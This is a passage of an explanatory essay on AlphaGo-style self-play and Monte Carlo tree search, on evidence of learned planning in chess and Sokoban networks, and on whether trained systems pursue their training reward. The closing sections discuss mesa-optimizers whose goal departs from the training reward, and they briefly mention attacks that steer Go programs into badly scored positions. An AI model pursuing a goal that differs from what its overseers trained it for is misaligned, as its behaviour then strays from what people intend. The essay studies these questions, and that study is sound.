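3. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. The margin guards against promoting a network that was merely lucky.

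If this process reached a policy that no choice of move could improve in any position, that policy's value function would equal v*. Training doesn't guarantee this in practice, because the network is approximate and learns only from the positions that occur in its games, so it can have blind spots.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the gain in power and efficiency mainly to the new algorithm, but network design evidently mattered a lot too. In tests on a fixed set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and using one network to both predict moves and score positions added roughly another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but scored positions more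 accurately, apparently because features that serve both tasks are less likely to reflect chance patterns in the data.

The paper also describes a network of the same design trained on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did (54.3% against 49.0%), yet the self-taught program played better within 24 hours of training. In the paper's table, the self-taught network has the lower error in predicting the results of professional games (0.177 against 0.207), although a sentence in the manuscript states the reverse. If the table is right, scoring learned from one program's games also worked quite well on games between people.

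The same cycle is still in use. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) ran it for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which distinguishes a likely draw from an even chance of winning or losing.

### KataGo's extra predictions

The cycle produces training data for the policy much faster than for the score, because each searched move gives the policy a new target but each game gives the score only one independent result. Shorter searches would allow more games, and so more results, but would give the policy poorer targets. In KataGo, Wu addressed this by searching thoroughly on a random quarter of the turns and quickly on the rest, and recording only the thorough searches for training.

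KataGo also gets more information from each finished game. Besides the winner, its network predicts who will own each point of the board and the winning margin. On a 19×19 board, the ownership prediction alone adds 361 training targets per game. When the network misjudges a corner, the error signal comes from that corner. For the winning margin, one part of the training error depends on predicting the exact number, and another is smaller when the prediction is close.

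Wu tested several of KataGo's improvements by removing them one at a time. Without the ownership and margin predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest effect of any component he tested. The predictions still helped even when the program was near professional level. He suggests that, in general, if a result is made up of smaller events, training a network to predict those events as well will probably help. Braun's chess program similarly predicts how long the game will last.

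KataGo also uses the predicted margin when it chooses moves. Its search maximises the usual +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus a smaller bonus for points. Wu added the bonus to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. The bonus levels off for large margins. With the settings used for most of the main training run, finishing ten points above the expected margin raises the score about as much as six extra percentage points of winning chance. KataGo can therefore choose a slightly riskier move that wins by more, which a program that scores only wins and losses would never do.

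## How search turns scores into moves

The simplest way to use a value network is to try every legal move, score the position it leads to, and play the move with the highest score. This is risky with learned values, because the network may well have got the highest of the 250 scores wrong. A program can catch many of these mistakes by looking at the opponent's replies, but it only has time to search a tiny part of the game tree.

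AlphaGo and its successors choose which part of the game tree to search by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows the tree one line of play at a time and returns most often to moves that have turned out well. The method is named after the Monte Carlo casino because early versions scored positions by playing games out at random. Coulom, and separately Kocsis and Szepesvári, proposed it in 2006, ten years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) credits it with raising Go programs from 14 kyu, the level of an average amateur, to 5 dan, which is advanced but below professional level.

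### One pass of the search

The program keeps a tree in memory, which at first contains only the current position. For each move in the tree it records a prior P, which is the probability the policy network gave the move before any search. It also records the number of visits N and the average score Q from those visits. Every pass has four steps:

1. *Select.* Starting at the current position, the program picks the move with the highest total of Q and a bonus, goes to the resulting position, and repeats this until it reaches a position it hasn't added to the tree yet.
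2. *Expand.* It adds this position and its legal moves to the tree, giving each move a prior and zero visits.
3. *Evaluate.* The value network scores the new position. If the game is over there, the rules supply the score.
4. *Back up.* The program goes back along the path to the root. For each move on the path, it adds one to N and includes the new score in Q. The score changes sign at each step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

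The last step takes little computation. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes it as three updates: N goes up by 1, a running total W goes up by the new score, and Q becomes W/N.

In AlphaGo Zero, a single run of the network produces both the priors and the score. The original AlphaGo got its priors from a separate policy network, which was too slow to run on every position the search reached. AlphaGo therefore added a position to the tree only after the search had taken the move leading to it about 40 times, and it adjusted this threshold to match the speed of its graphics processors.

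The program can stop after any number of passes and play the best move found so far, which is useful in a timed game. Once the opponent has replied, it keeps the part of the tree below the moves played and discards the rest. In matches, AlphaGo also continued searching while its opponent was thinking.

### The selection rule

In the first step, the program picks the move with the highest value of

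Q + c × P × √n / (1 + N)

- Q is the move's average score so far, from the side of the player choosing.
- c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus.
- P is the move's prior.
- n is the total number of visits so far to all the moves in this position.
- N is the number of visits to this move.

Q draws the search back to moves that have scored well. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that look plausible but have had few visits. The bonus is proportional to the prior, and the first visit halves it. A move's bonus slowly grows while the search visits other moves, because √n keeps rising. For a move that gets most of the visits, N grows much faster than √n, so the bonus shrinks towards zero, and whether the search stays with the move depends on its average score.

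The larger c is, the more moves the search tries before concentrating on one. Silver and colleagues set c to 5 in AlphaGo, and Braun set it to 1.5 in his chess program. For AlphaGo Zero, an automatic procedure tuned the search settings for the best results in self-play.

An unvisited move has no average score, so the program has to assume one. AlphaGo Zero assumes 0, the score of an even game. This makes the search behave differently in good and bad positions. If every move tried so far has scored −0.8, the untried ones look much better at 0, and the search will sample many of them. If the first move scores 0.8, the others look poor, and the search may not visit them for a long time. Braun's program avoids much of this by starting each unvisited move slightly below the current estimate for the position.

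### A search among three moves

Suppose Black has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The value network scores the positions after A and B at −0.1 for Black and the position after C at 0.4. The constant c is 1, and unvisited moves start at Q = 0. Black would choose C based on the scores alone and A based on the priors alone.

Before the first pass n is 0, so every bonus is 0 and the three moves tie. The program breaks the tie by prior and tries A, which scores −0.1. Now n is 1, and the totals are

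A: −0.1 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.25

B: 0 + 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.2

C: 0 + 0.1 × 1/1 = 0.1

The search therefore tries A again. The position after A is already in the tree, so this second pass goes one move deeper and scores White's most likely reply. Suppose this reply and the other replies to A that later passes reach also score −0.1 for Black. The table shows each move's total before every pass.

| Pass | √n | A | B | C | Move tried | Score for Black |
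| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.100 | A | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.414 | 0.230 | 0.283 | 0.141 | B | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.732 | 0.304 | 0.073 | 0.173 | A | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.200 | A | −0.1 |
| 6 | 2.236 | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.224 | C | 0.4 |
| 7 | 2.449 | 0.243 | 0.145 | 0.522 | C | −0.6 |
| 8 | 2.646 | 0.270 | 0.165 | −0.012 | A | |

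The search doesn't visit C until the sixth pass because C's prior is low. By then A has had four visits, which have cut its bonus to 0.7 × 2.236/5 = 0.313, and its total is 0.213. C's total is 0.1 × 2.236 = 0.224, just above A's, so the search visits C. The visit gives C a score of 0.4, and on the seventh pass C is far ahead, with a total of 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.449/2 = 0.522.

On its second look at C, the search goes one move deeper and finds a white reply worth −0.6 to Black. C's average falls to (0.4 − 0.6)/2 = −0.1, the same as A's and B's. Its bonus is now 0.1 × 2.646/3 = 0.088, so its total is −0.012 and the search returns to A.

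If that second look and all later ones had also given a score of 0.4, C would have received ten visits before A got its fifth. C would then have had 10 of the first 15 visits, although the policy network had given it a probability of only 10%.

An average of −0.1 still overrates C if White's reply really is worth −0.6, because a competent opponent will play it. The search corrects this gradually. It uses the same selection rule for White's moves, with scores from White's side, so it keeps returning to a reply that has scored 0.6 for White. If the next eight passes through C all follow this reply and return the same score, C's average after ten visits will be (0.4 − 9 × 0.6)/10 = −0.5. The average approaches the minimax score as long as visits concentrate on the best reply. Silver and colleagues note that some versions of the method converge on perfect play if the search continues without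 limit, but a real search has to stop long before it converges.

### Choosing the move to play

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. In the classic method, as Świechowski and colleagues describe it, the program plays the move with the highest average instead. In the example, after six passes, C has the highest average, 0.4, but from only one visit, and the next pass shows that this was too high. A has the most visits, with four. According to Silver and colleagues, the visit count is less sensitive to outliers than the average. A move can get a high average by luck, but it usually needs to keep scoring well to collect many visits. If the two criteria disagree, AlphaGo extends its search.

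The most visited path through the tree is the program's prediction of the most likely line of play. The 2016 paper shows this line for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui. Fan Hui replied differently, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the move AlphaGo had predicted.

Visit counts also supply the training targets for the policy network. After seven passes in the example, A has 4 visits, B has 1 and C has 2, so their shares are 57%, 14% and 29%. Seven passes are far too few for a good target. Training on this position would raise C's prior from 10% towards 29%, even though the last pass found a strong reply to C.

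Another reason very short searches make poor targets is that their visit counts mostly reproduce the priors, so the network learns little from them. Braun tried an automatic controller that moved search effort from easy positions to contested ones. It brought the targets closer to those of a deep search for about the same total effort, but the networks trained this way ended up roughly 60–100 Elo points weaker. One explanation he suggests is that the network learned almost nothing from the easy positions, some of which got only an eighth of the normal search.

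### Mixing the value network with playouts

The original AlphaGo scored each new position in two ways. The value network gave a score v, and a fast policy played one game from there to the end, with result z. The search then used the mixture

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

with λ set to 0.5, so both counted equally. If the network gives a position 0.2 and the playout ends in a loss, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. A single playout is very noisy, but Q averages over all the visits to a move, so most of the noise cancels out in the moves that matter.

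The playout policy had to be fast because it chose every move to the end of the game. It used only small patterns of stones and took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. One processor thread could run about a thousand playouts per second from an empty board. The playout policy matched the human expert's move 24.2% of the time, less than half the policy network's rate.

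When AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's score and the playout score, it won 99% of its games against a version that used only the value network and 95% against one that used only playouts. The two scores tend to be wrong in different positions, and if one is right and the other is off by 0.4, their average is off by 0.2.

Silver and colleagues dropped playouts in AlphaGo Zero, which had a much better value network. Mixing in playouts had made up for weaknesses in the 2015 networks, and stronger programs have since done without them.

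### Move 37

In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its move 37 surprised everyone watching. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond to the move and later said it had convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

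Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page about the match, gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Dean explains that this figure came from the policy network trained on human games, and that it estimates how likely a strong human was to play there. A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture interprets it the same way. AlphaGo itself does not choose at random, but plays the move its search visited most.

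The selection rule explains how a program can play a move with such a low prior. With c = 5, as in the 2016 paper, an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.0005 × √n, which is 0.05 after 10,000 visits to other moves and 0.5 after a million. In a fairly even position, where the alternatives have totals close to 0, the search would try the move after thousands of visits. The version that played Lee Sedol may have used other settings. From the first visit on, the move's own scores count. If they are better than those of the alternatives, the move will get most of the visits and its prior will soon stop mattering.

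AlphaGo's search looked some way down the likely lines of play, and its value network scored the positions it reached. Those scores estimate the final result, so they can reflect a benefit that appears only a hundred moves later. AlphaGo could therefore have found move 37 without searching a hundred moves ahead.

AlphaGo's designers used the policy trained on human games for the search's priors. It worked better there than their self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player. They suggest this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play policy concentrates on a single best one.

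AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, so it needed another source of variety. During self-play, it replaced a quarter of each prior at the root with random noise so that any move might get a visit, though the search could still reject bad moves.

A low prior on an opponent's good move can hurt the program. In game four, Lee's 78th move helped him win, and Google DeepMind puts the odds of that move being played at 1 in 10,000. The search takes its priors for the opponent's replies from the same policy network, so it may visit a reply with a prior this low only a few times, or never.

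### What search added in AlphaGo

Far stronger programs have since replaced AlphaGo and all its opponents, but the early measurements of AlphaGo are still useful because Silver and colleagues tested so many variants of it. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GnuGo. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi after giving each of them four free stones at the start.

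Every opponent except GnuGo also used Monte Carlo tree search, so these results mainly show how much the networks added to search and don't isolate the contribution of search itself. Comparing AlphaGo's own components separates the two contributions better. Some variants replaced the policy network's priors with those of a simpler policy based on small patterns.

| How the program scored positions | Elo with policy network | Elo with simpler priors |
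| --- | --- | --- |
| Value network and playouts | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Playouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |
| No search | 1,517 | |

Search raised the policy network's rating from 1,517 to 2,890. But search with playouts and the simpler priors rated only 1,457, slightly below the policy network without search. Both were below the Go program Crazy Stone, which rated 1,929. So neither search nor the policy network was very strong on its own, and most of the gain came from combining them.

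Small differences in such ratings should be treated with some caution. The version with only playouts rated 239 points above the one with only the value network, which predicts that it would win about 80% of their games, but it won 61%. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that Elo ratings assume all players can be placed on a single scale, and strength in a game may not be that simple. One program can do better than another against third parties without dominating it head to head.

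Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero with and without search means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody could have measured that win rate directly. Ratings this far apart depend on the results of games involving many players rated in between.

The AlphaGo tests also show diminishing returns from more computing power. The program ran its search passes in parallel threads. Going from one thread to two added 190 rating points, while going from 16 to 32 added 89. A cluster with 280 graphics processors, 35 times as many as the single machine had, rated only 278 points higher.

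Part of the decline comes from running passes in parallel, because the search must choose moves for each pass before the scores from the others are available. To keep the passes from all following the same sequence of moves, AlphaGo temporarily counted each unfinished pass as three lost games, which made the others less likely to follow its path.

### Recent measurements

In 2026, Braun measured the effect of search by giving a single chess network different numbers of passes per move. The program ran its passes one at a time in the searches of 100 and 1,000, 4 at a time in the search of 10,000, and 16 at a time in the search of 100,000. Grouping the passes may have slightly weakened its play in the two longest searches. Braun estimated the program's rating at each search length from 100 games against the engine Stockfish 13, with a margin of error of roughly 50 points.

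| Passes per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The total gain of about 1,600 points is similar to the gains in AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, although the game and the rating scale are different. Half of it comes from the first 100 passes. In a separate test with between 200 and 1,600 passes, each doubling added about 81 points. In 27.6% of positions, the program chose a different move after 10,000 passes than after 600.

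Braun also tested running passes in parallel. At 1,000 passes per move, running 16 at a time shortened a match from about 18 minutes to less than two. The program's rating fell by about 45 points, which is within the margin of error. At 100 passes per move, the same setting lowered the rating by about 235 points, because a short search leaves little time to make up for badly chosen passes.

Braun found that a program can't reliably save time by stopping its search once most visits go to one move. More search helped little in positions that were already decided, or where the visits were spread very widely. It helped most in contested positions where the visits were already moderately concentrated, and a simple stopping rule would often end the search too early there.

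### Errors that search can hide

A program can earn a high rating with search even if its network's scores are inaccurate. Grupen and colleagues tested this in tic-tac-toe, a game small enough that they could compare the network's score with the true result in every legal position. Their program, trained by the AlphaZero method, soon played perfectly. Yet its value output was badly wrong in many positions, sometimes confidently predicting a loss where the player to move could win. In some of these positions, the policy output still gave the winning move a high probability. AlphaZero's training formula doesn't require the two outputs to be consistent.

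The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. Search usually keeps a strong player away from such positions, so the errors don't affect its results. But an opponent can steer the game towards these positions, and some attacks on Go programs succeed even against very deep search. Grupen and colleagues reduced the average error by up to 55% with two changes to training. Their program sometimes chose moves from the value output alone, and it trained on rotated or mirrored boards for which the network's score had changed the most.

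### Trading training for search

A programmer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a better network or to search more during play. Jones compared the two in Hex, a game where each of two players tries to connect their own two sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. He then tested snapshots from the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

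At a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training computation replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search. A program that searches 225 positions per move could therefore play equally well searching only one, given 100 times as much training. With one position, the minimum, the program plays directly from the network's output, and a well-trained network can still play strongly.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions that might occur. Which option uses less compute also depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once but search runs at every move. Extra training therefore saves compute overall for a program that will play millions of games, but may not for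 one that will play a single match.

Jones also found that, over the range where strength rises steadily with training, a program with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two thirds of their games. The odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Jones wonders whether Hex might reduce to something similar, with each program choosing the best from a pool of strategies, but he treats the matching odds as a coincidence until someone finds them in other games.

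Some evidence from other games suggests that strength rises predictably with training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. The ten-to-fifteen ratio comes only from Hex, on a board with 81 points and simple rules. The ratio could be quite different in 19×19 Go, where a ladder can run across the whole board.

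## Planning without a visible search, and having a goal

AlphaGo's planning is visible because its programmers can print out the search tree, with a score beside every move. A network that goes straight from the board to a move has no such tree. It may rely on recognition alone, or it may do something like a search using its internal numbers. Whether the second possibility counts as planning depends on the definition. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts differently as a result. This definition doesn't require a tree in memory or a separate value network.

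### Grandmaster chess from a single network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to reproduce the move scores of a chess program that searches. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This gave 15.3 billion scores, each an estimated chance of winning, and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the largest with 270 million weights, to predict the scores. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. It treats its input as a list of items and passes information between them in a step called attention.

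The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's reply. In blitz, a fast form of chess, it reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorizing boards can't explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches boards that were not in the training data. The program also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles that required a whole winning sequence, while AlphaZero solved 95.6% using 400 passes of search per move.

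Its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap between this and its rating against people. People resign lost games, while programs play on. The two groups of opponents may not share a common rating scale, and programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the AlphaZero method, with and without search.

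| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 passes per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The new transformer rated 2,299 in this tournament, about level with Leela's policy network. Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the training scores, rated 2,711. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close that gap, and they warn that the programs differ too much in training and input for exact comparisons.

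The designers also describe two faults that come from the training data. The network receives the current board but not the earlier ones, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes a chess game a draw. The designers added a check that sets a move's score to 50% if it would complete the repetition, but the program still can't detect a forced repetition in advance.

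The other fault appears in won positions. The training data scored every forced checkmate as 100%, however long it took, so nothing in the scores favors a quick one. In one game the program chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. It may also switch from one winning plan to another without finishing any, and can then end up with a draw or make a losing mistake. To address this, the designers used Stockfish when the top five moves all score above 99%, so the program does rely on search in these positions.

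Training also involved search, since Stockfish searched to produce the scores. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on Leela's networks, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The resulting program doesn't search in most positions, but it still uses a score. In a test with smaller networks, one that scored moves solved 83.3% of the puzzles, while one that learned only to predict Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Much of this difference is probably due to the amount of data, because each position supplies about 30 scored moves but only one best move.

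### Future moves inside a chess network

A rating doesn't show how a network chooses its moves. To find out, researchers can train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact from the network's internal numbers, called activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the output changes.

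Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did both with Leela's policy network, which has a Lichess rating of over 2,600 without search. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares through its 15 layers. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If activations on h4 affect the choice of the knight move, the network is probably taking the later rook move into account.

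For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing one piece, that altered the network's preferred move. They then ran the network on the original board, but with one square's activations copied from the changed board. When that square was the destination of the third move (h4 in the example), copying at layer 10 weakened the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

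They also found an attention connection that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one value to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

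These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that it compares several lines of play, which is what a search does. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that the network solved, so it may look ahead much less in ordinary positions. They don't claim to know what algorithm the network uses.

Later studies suggest that Leela does process more than one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative sequences of moves, though how much it does so depends strongly on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits the computation of a newer Leela network into many small components called features,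 most of which respond to a recognisable pattern on the board. For the two moves the network rated highest in a position, the most influential features overlapped by only 7% on average. The network therefore seems to process its candidate moves largely in parallel.

In one position that Lin and colleagues studied closely, White could give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When they altered the activations so that h7 registered as defended by a black rook, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. When they removed the feature that registered White's own pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6%, although the pawn had nothing to do with the checkmate. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. This evidence comes from a single position, and some of their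 labels for tactical features are right only about 70% of the time.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped computing after each layer. They found the same kind of mistake in 8,648 puzzles, where a middle layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. In 87.3% of the puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Shifting the activations away from safe play recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

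Leela also has a value output, which shares most of its layers with the policy. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, the value output gave the position after the correct move a better score than the position after the move the network chose. So a network can choose the wrong move even when its own value output favors the correct one.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The clearest evidence of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that keeps a grid of numbers in memory and updates it several times before each move. The network learned from rewards, and it had no simulator to search with and no instruction to plan.

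The researchers trained a probe to read from the network's memory, for each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. When drawn as arrows, the probe's predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its planned routes became more accurate.

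They then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and added activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. When the choice was between routes for the player, the network took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. When it was between routes for a box, the figure was 56–81%. With random activations of similar size, the success rate was about 30% for the player's routes, with a very wide spread, and 4–32% for the boxes' routes.

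Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to particular weights in a network of the same design. Of the 96 grids in the network's memory, 59 directly record the routes of the boxes and the player. Erasing what these 59 carried over from one step to the next cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

The weights extend each route one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The weights therefore contain part of a transition function that nobody supplied. Based on this description, the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, and the network solved a 40×40 level after training only on 10×10 ones.

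The Sokoban network meets all three parts of Bush and colleagues' definition, so a system can learn to plan without an explicit search. But the network's memory has the same layout as the Sokoban board, which makes a route easy to store and easy for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues say it is an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Three claims about having a goal

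The statement that AlphaGo is trying to win could mean that its behaviour fits the description of maximising a score, that it computes a score and acts on it, or that it has the goal it was trained on. These claims can come apart, as three players show: AlphaGo with its search, its policy network alone, and an imaginary table that lists the move AlphaGo would play in every state. (The table would be far too large to build.)

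Any behaviour can be described as maximising some score. If a score gives 1 to whatever a player does and 0 to everything else, even a player who passes on every turn maximises it perfectly. The description is informative only if the score is much simpler than a list of the moves and doesn't have to change to fit each new move. A score of +1 for a win meets both conditions. It describes the table and AlphaGo equally well, because they make the same moves, and the policy network somewhat less well, because it plays worse.

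AlphaGo with search also computes a score and acts on it. If a programmer reversed the sign of every score that reached the search, AlphaGo would look for ways to lose, though clumsily, because its priors would still favour good moves. The table contains no score to reverse, so the programmer would have to rewrite it entry by entry to make it lose. The policy network is harder to classify because it outputs probabilities for moves, not estimates of who will win, but it might still weigh future positions internally, as Leela's network does. Only experiments on its activations could show this.

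The argument that a system has the goal it was trained on is also strongest for AlphaGo with search, because the scores in its search estimate the game's outcome, which was the training reward. The scores don't match that reward perfectly, because the value network learned from games between weaker players.

The policy network came in two versions, one trained to imitate people and the other to win. If training fixes the goal, the two have different goals, even though they have the same design and the same kind of output. The table was never trained. Whoever filled it in copied AlphaGo's moves but not the computation behind them.

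A critic could reasonably say that a lookup table of moves that beats every opponent wants to win in any sense that matters to the opponent, as long as the rules stay the same. If the organisers raised White's compensation from 7.5 points to 20.5, the table would keep playing for the old target. AlphaGo could score its playouts under the new rule immediately, but its value network would need retraining. Even AlphaGo's pursuit of a win is therefore partly calculated during the game and partly fixed by training.

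### Predicting the win but not the moves

People often attribute a goal to a player because it helps them predict what will happen. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky can't tell players at this level apart by their moves, so for either one he would predict the best move he could find himself. But because he believes Kasparov is stronger, he can still make the testable prediction that the game will end in a position where Kasparov has won.

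In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. The probabilities of each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but the reader argues that predicting the result of Kasparov's game requires knowing that he is trying to win, as well as the probabilities of his moves.

This isn't quite right. Anyone who had the true probabilities of both players' moves in every position could play out many games and count Kasparov's wins without knowing what he wanted. Yudkowsky doesn't have those probabilities, but knowing what Kasparov wants partly makes up for that.

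Ratings can also make up for not knowing the players' goal, since they predict how often a player will win. Knowing the goal is more useful when there are no past games to go on. If the two grandmasters agreed to play a new variant in which the player who gets checkmated wins, their ratings might not predict who would win, but anyone could predict that both would try to get checkmated.

Predicting outcomes this way supports the claim about behaviour but not the other two, because in ordinary games a prediction that the table will win would be right as often as a prediction that AlphaGo will win.

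### The training reward and the system's own goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against the assumption that a system trained with rewards will come to seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task were to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward. Turner sees no reason to expect training alone to produce such an agent, because a reward is a number that changes the weights. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Vladimir Mikulik similarly argues that training can optimize a system for reward without making reward its goal.

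The training of AlphaGo's self-play policy illustrates the argument. The training rule used the outcome z to adjust the network's weights, but the network never received z as an input or had to estimate it. Training could therefore improve the network's play without necessarily creating an internal representation of winning. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to this kind of training, in which rewards adjust a policy directly and the program doesn't learn a model to plan with.

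His critics think the exceptions matter a lot. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply to the essay, reports that the writer gwern thinks reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. AlphaGo's search is a natural candidate for such an algorithm, because it picks moves using a learned estimate of the outcome used as the training reward.

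Much of the disagreement about programs like AlphaGo comes from confusing two meanings of "reward". One is the formula that gives +1 for a won board. AlphaGo's search aims for boards that this formula rewards, so if a bug made the formula count certain lost boards as wins, the search would aim for those too. The other meaning is the event in training when a number changes the weights. AlphaGo's simulator contains only stones and the rules of Go, so the search can't represent that event or seek it. Turner's test can't distinguish seeking the +1 from seeking the win in a normal game of Go, because the two always come together.

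*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between a target state, which guides an agent's actions, and a success metric, which guides its learning. An agent whose training has ended, such as AlphaGo during its match with Lee Sedol, still chooses actions but no longer learns, whereas people keep learning while they act.

The Sokoban network's goal differs from its training reward. During training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so a long route should have been worth less than a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such difference in the activations that represent routes. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and they could make it take the longer one by interfering with this process. They call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning,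 and they regard the difference between its goal and the training reward as harmless.

However, the comparison between a route's activations and a score is their interpretation. The network also has a separate value output, which they think probably counts the squares on the planned routes. If so, the network does track the penalty for each step, but not in the part that chooses the route.

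## Where the score goes wrong inside Go

A program that searches for high scores can go wrong in two ways. Its outcome score may reward a result other than the one people want, or its value network may predict the wrong winner even though the outcome score is right. Training a more accurate value network helps only with the second problem. If the outcome score rewards the wrong result, a more accurate network makes the program better at reaching that result.

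### Winning and winning by more

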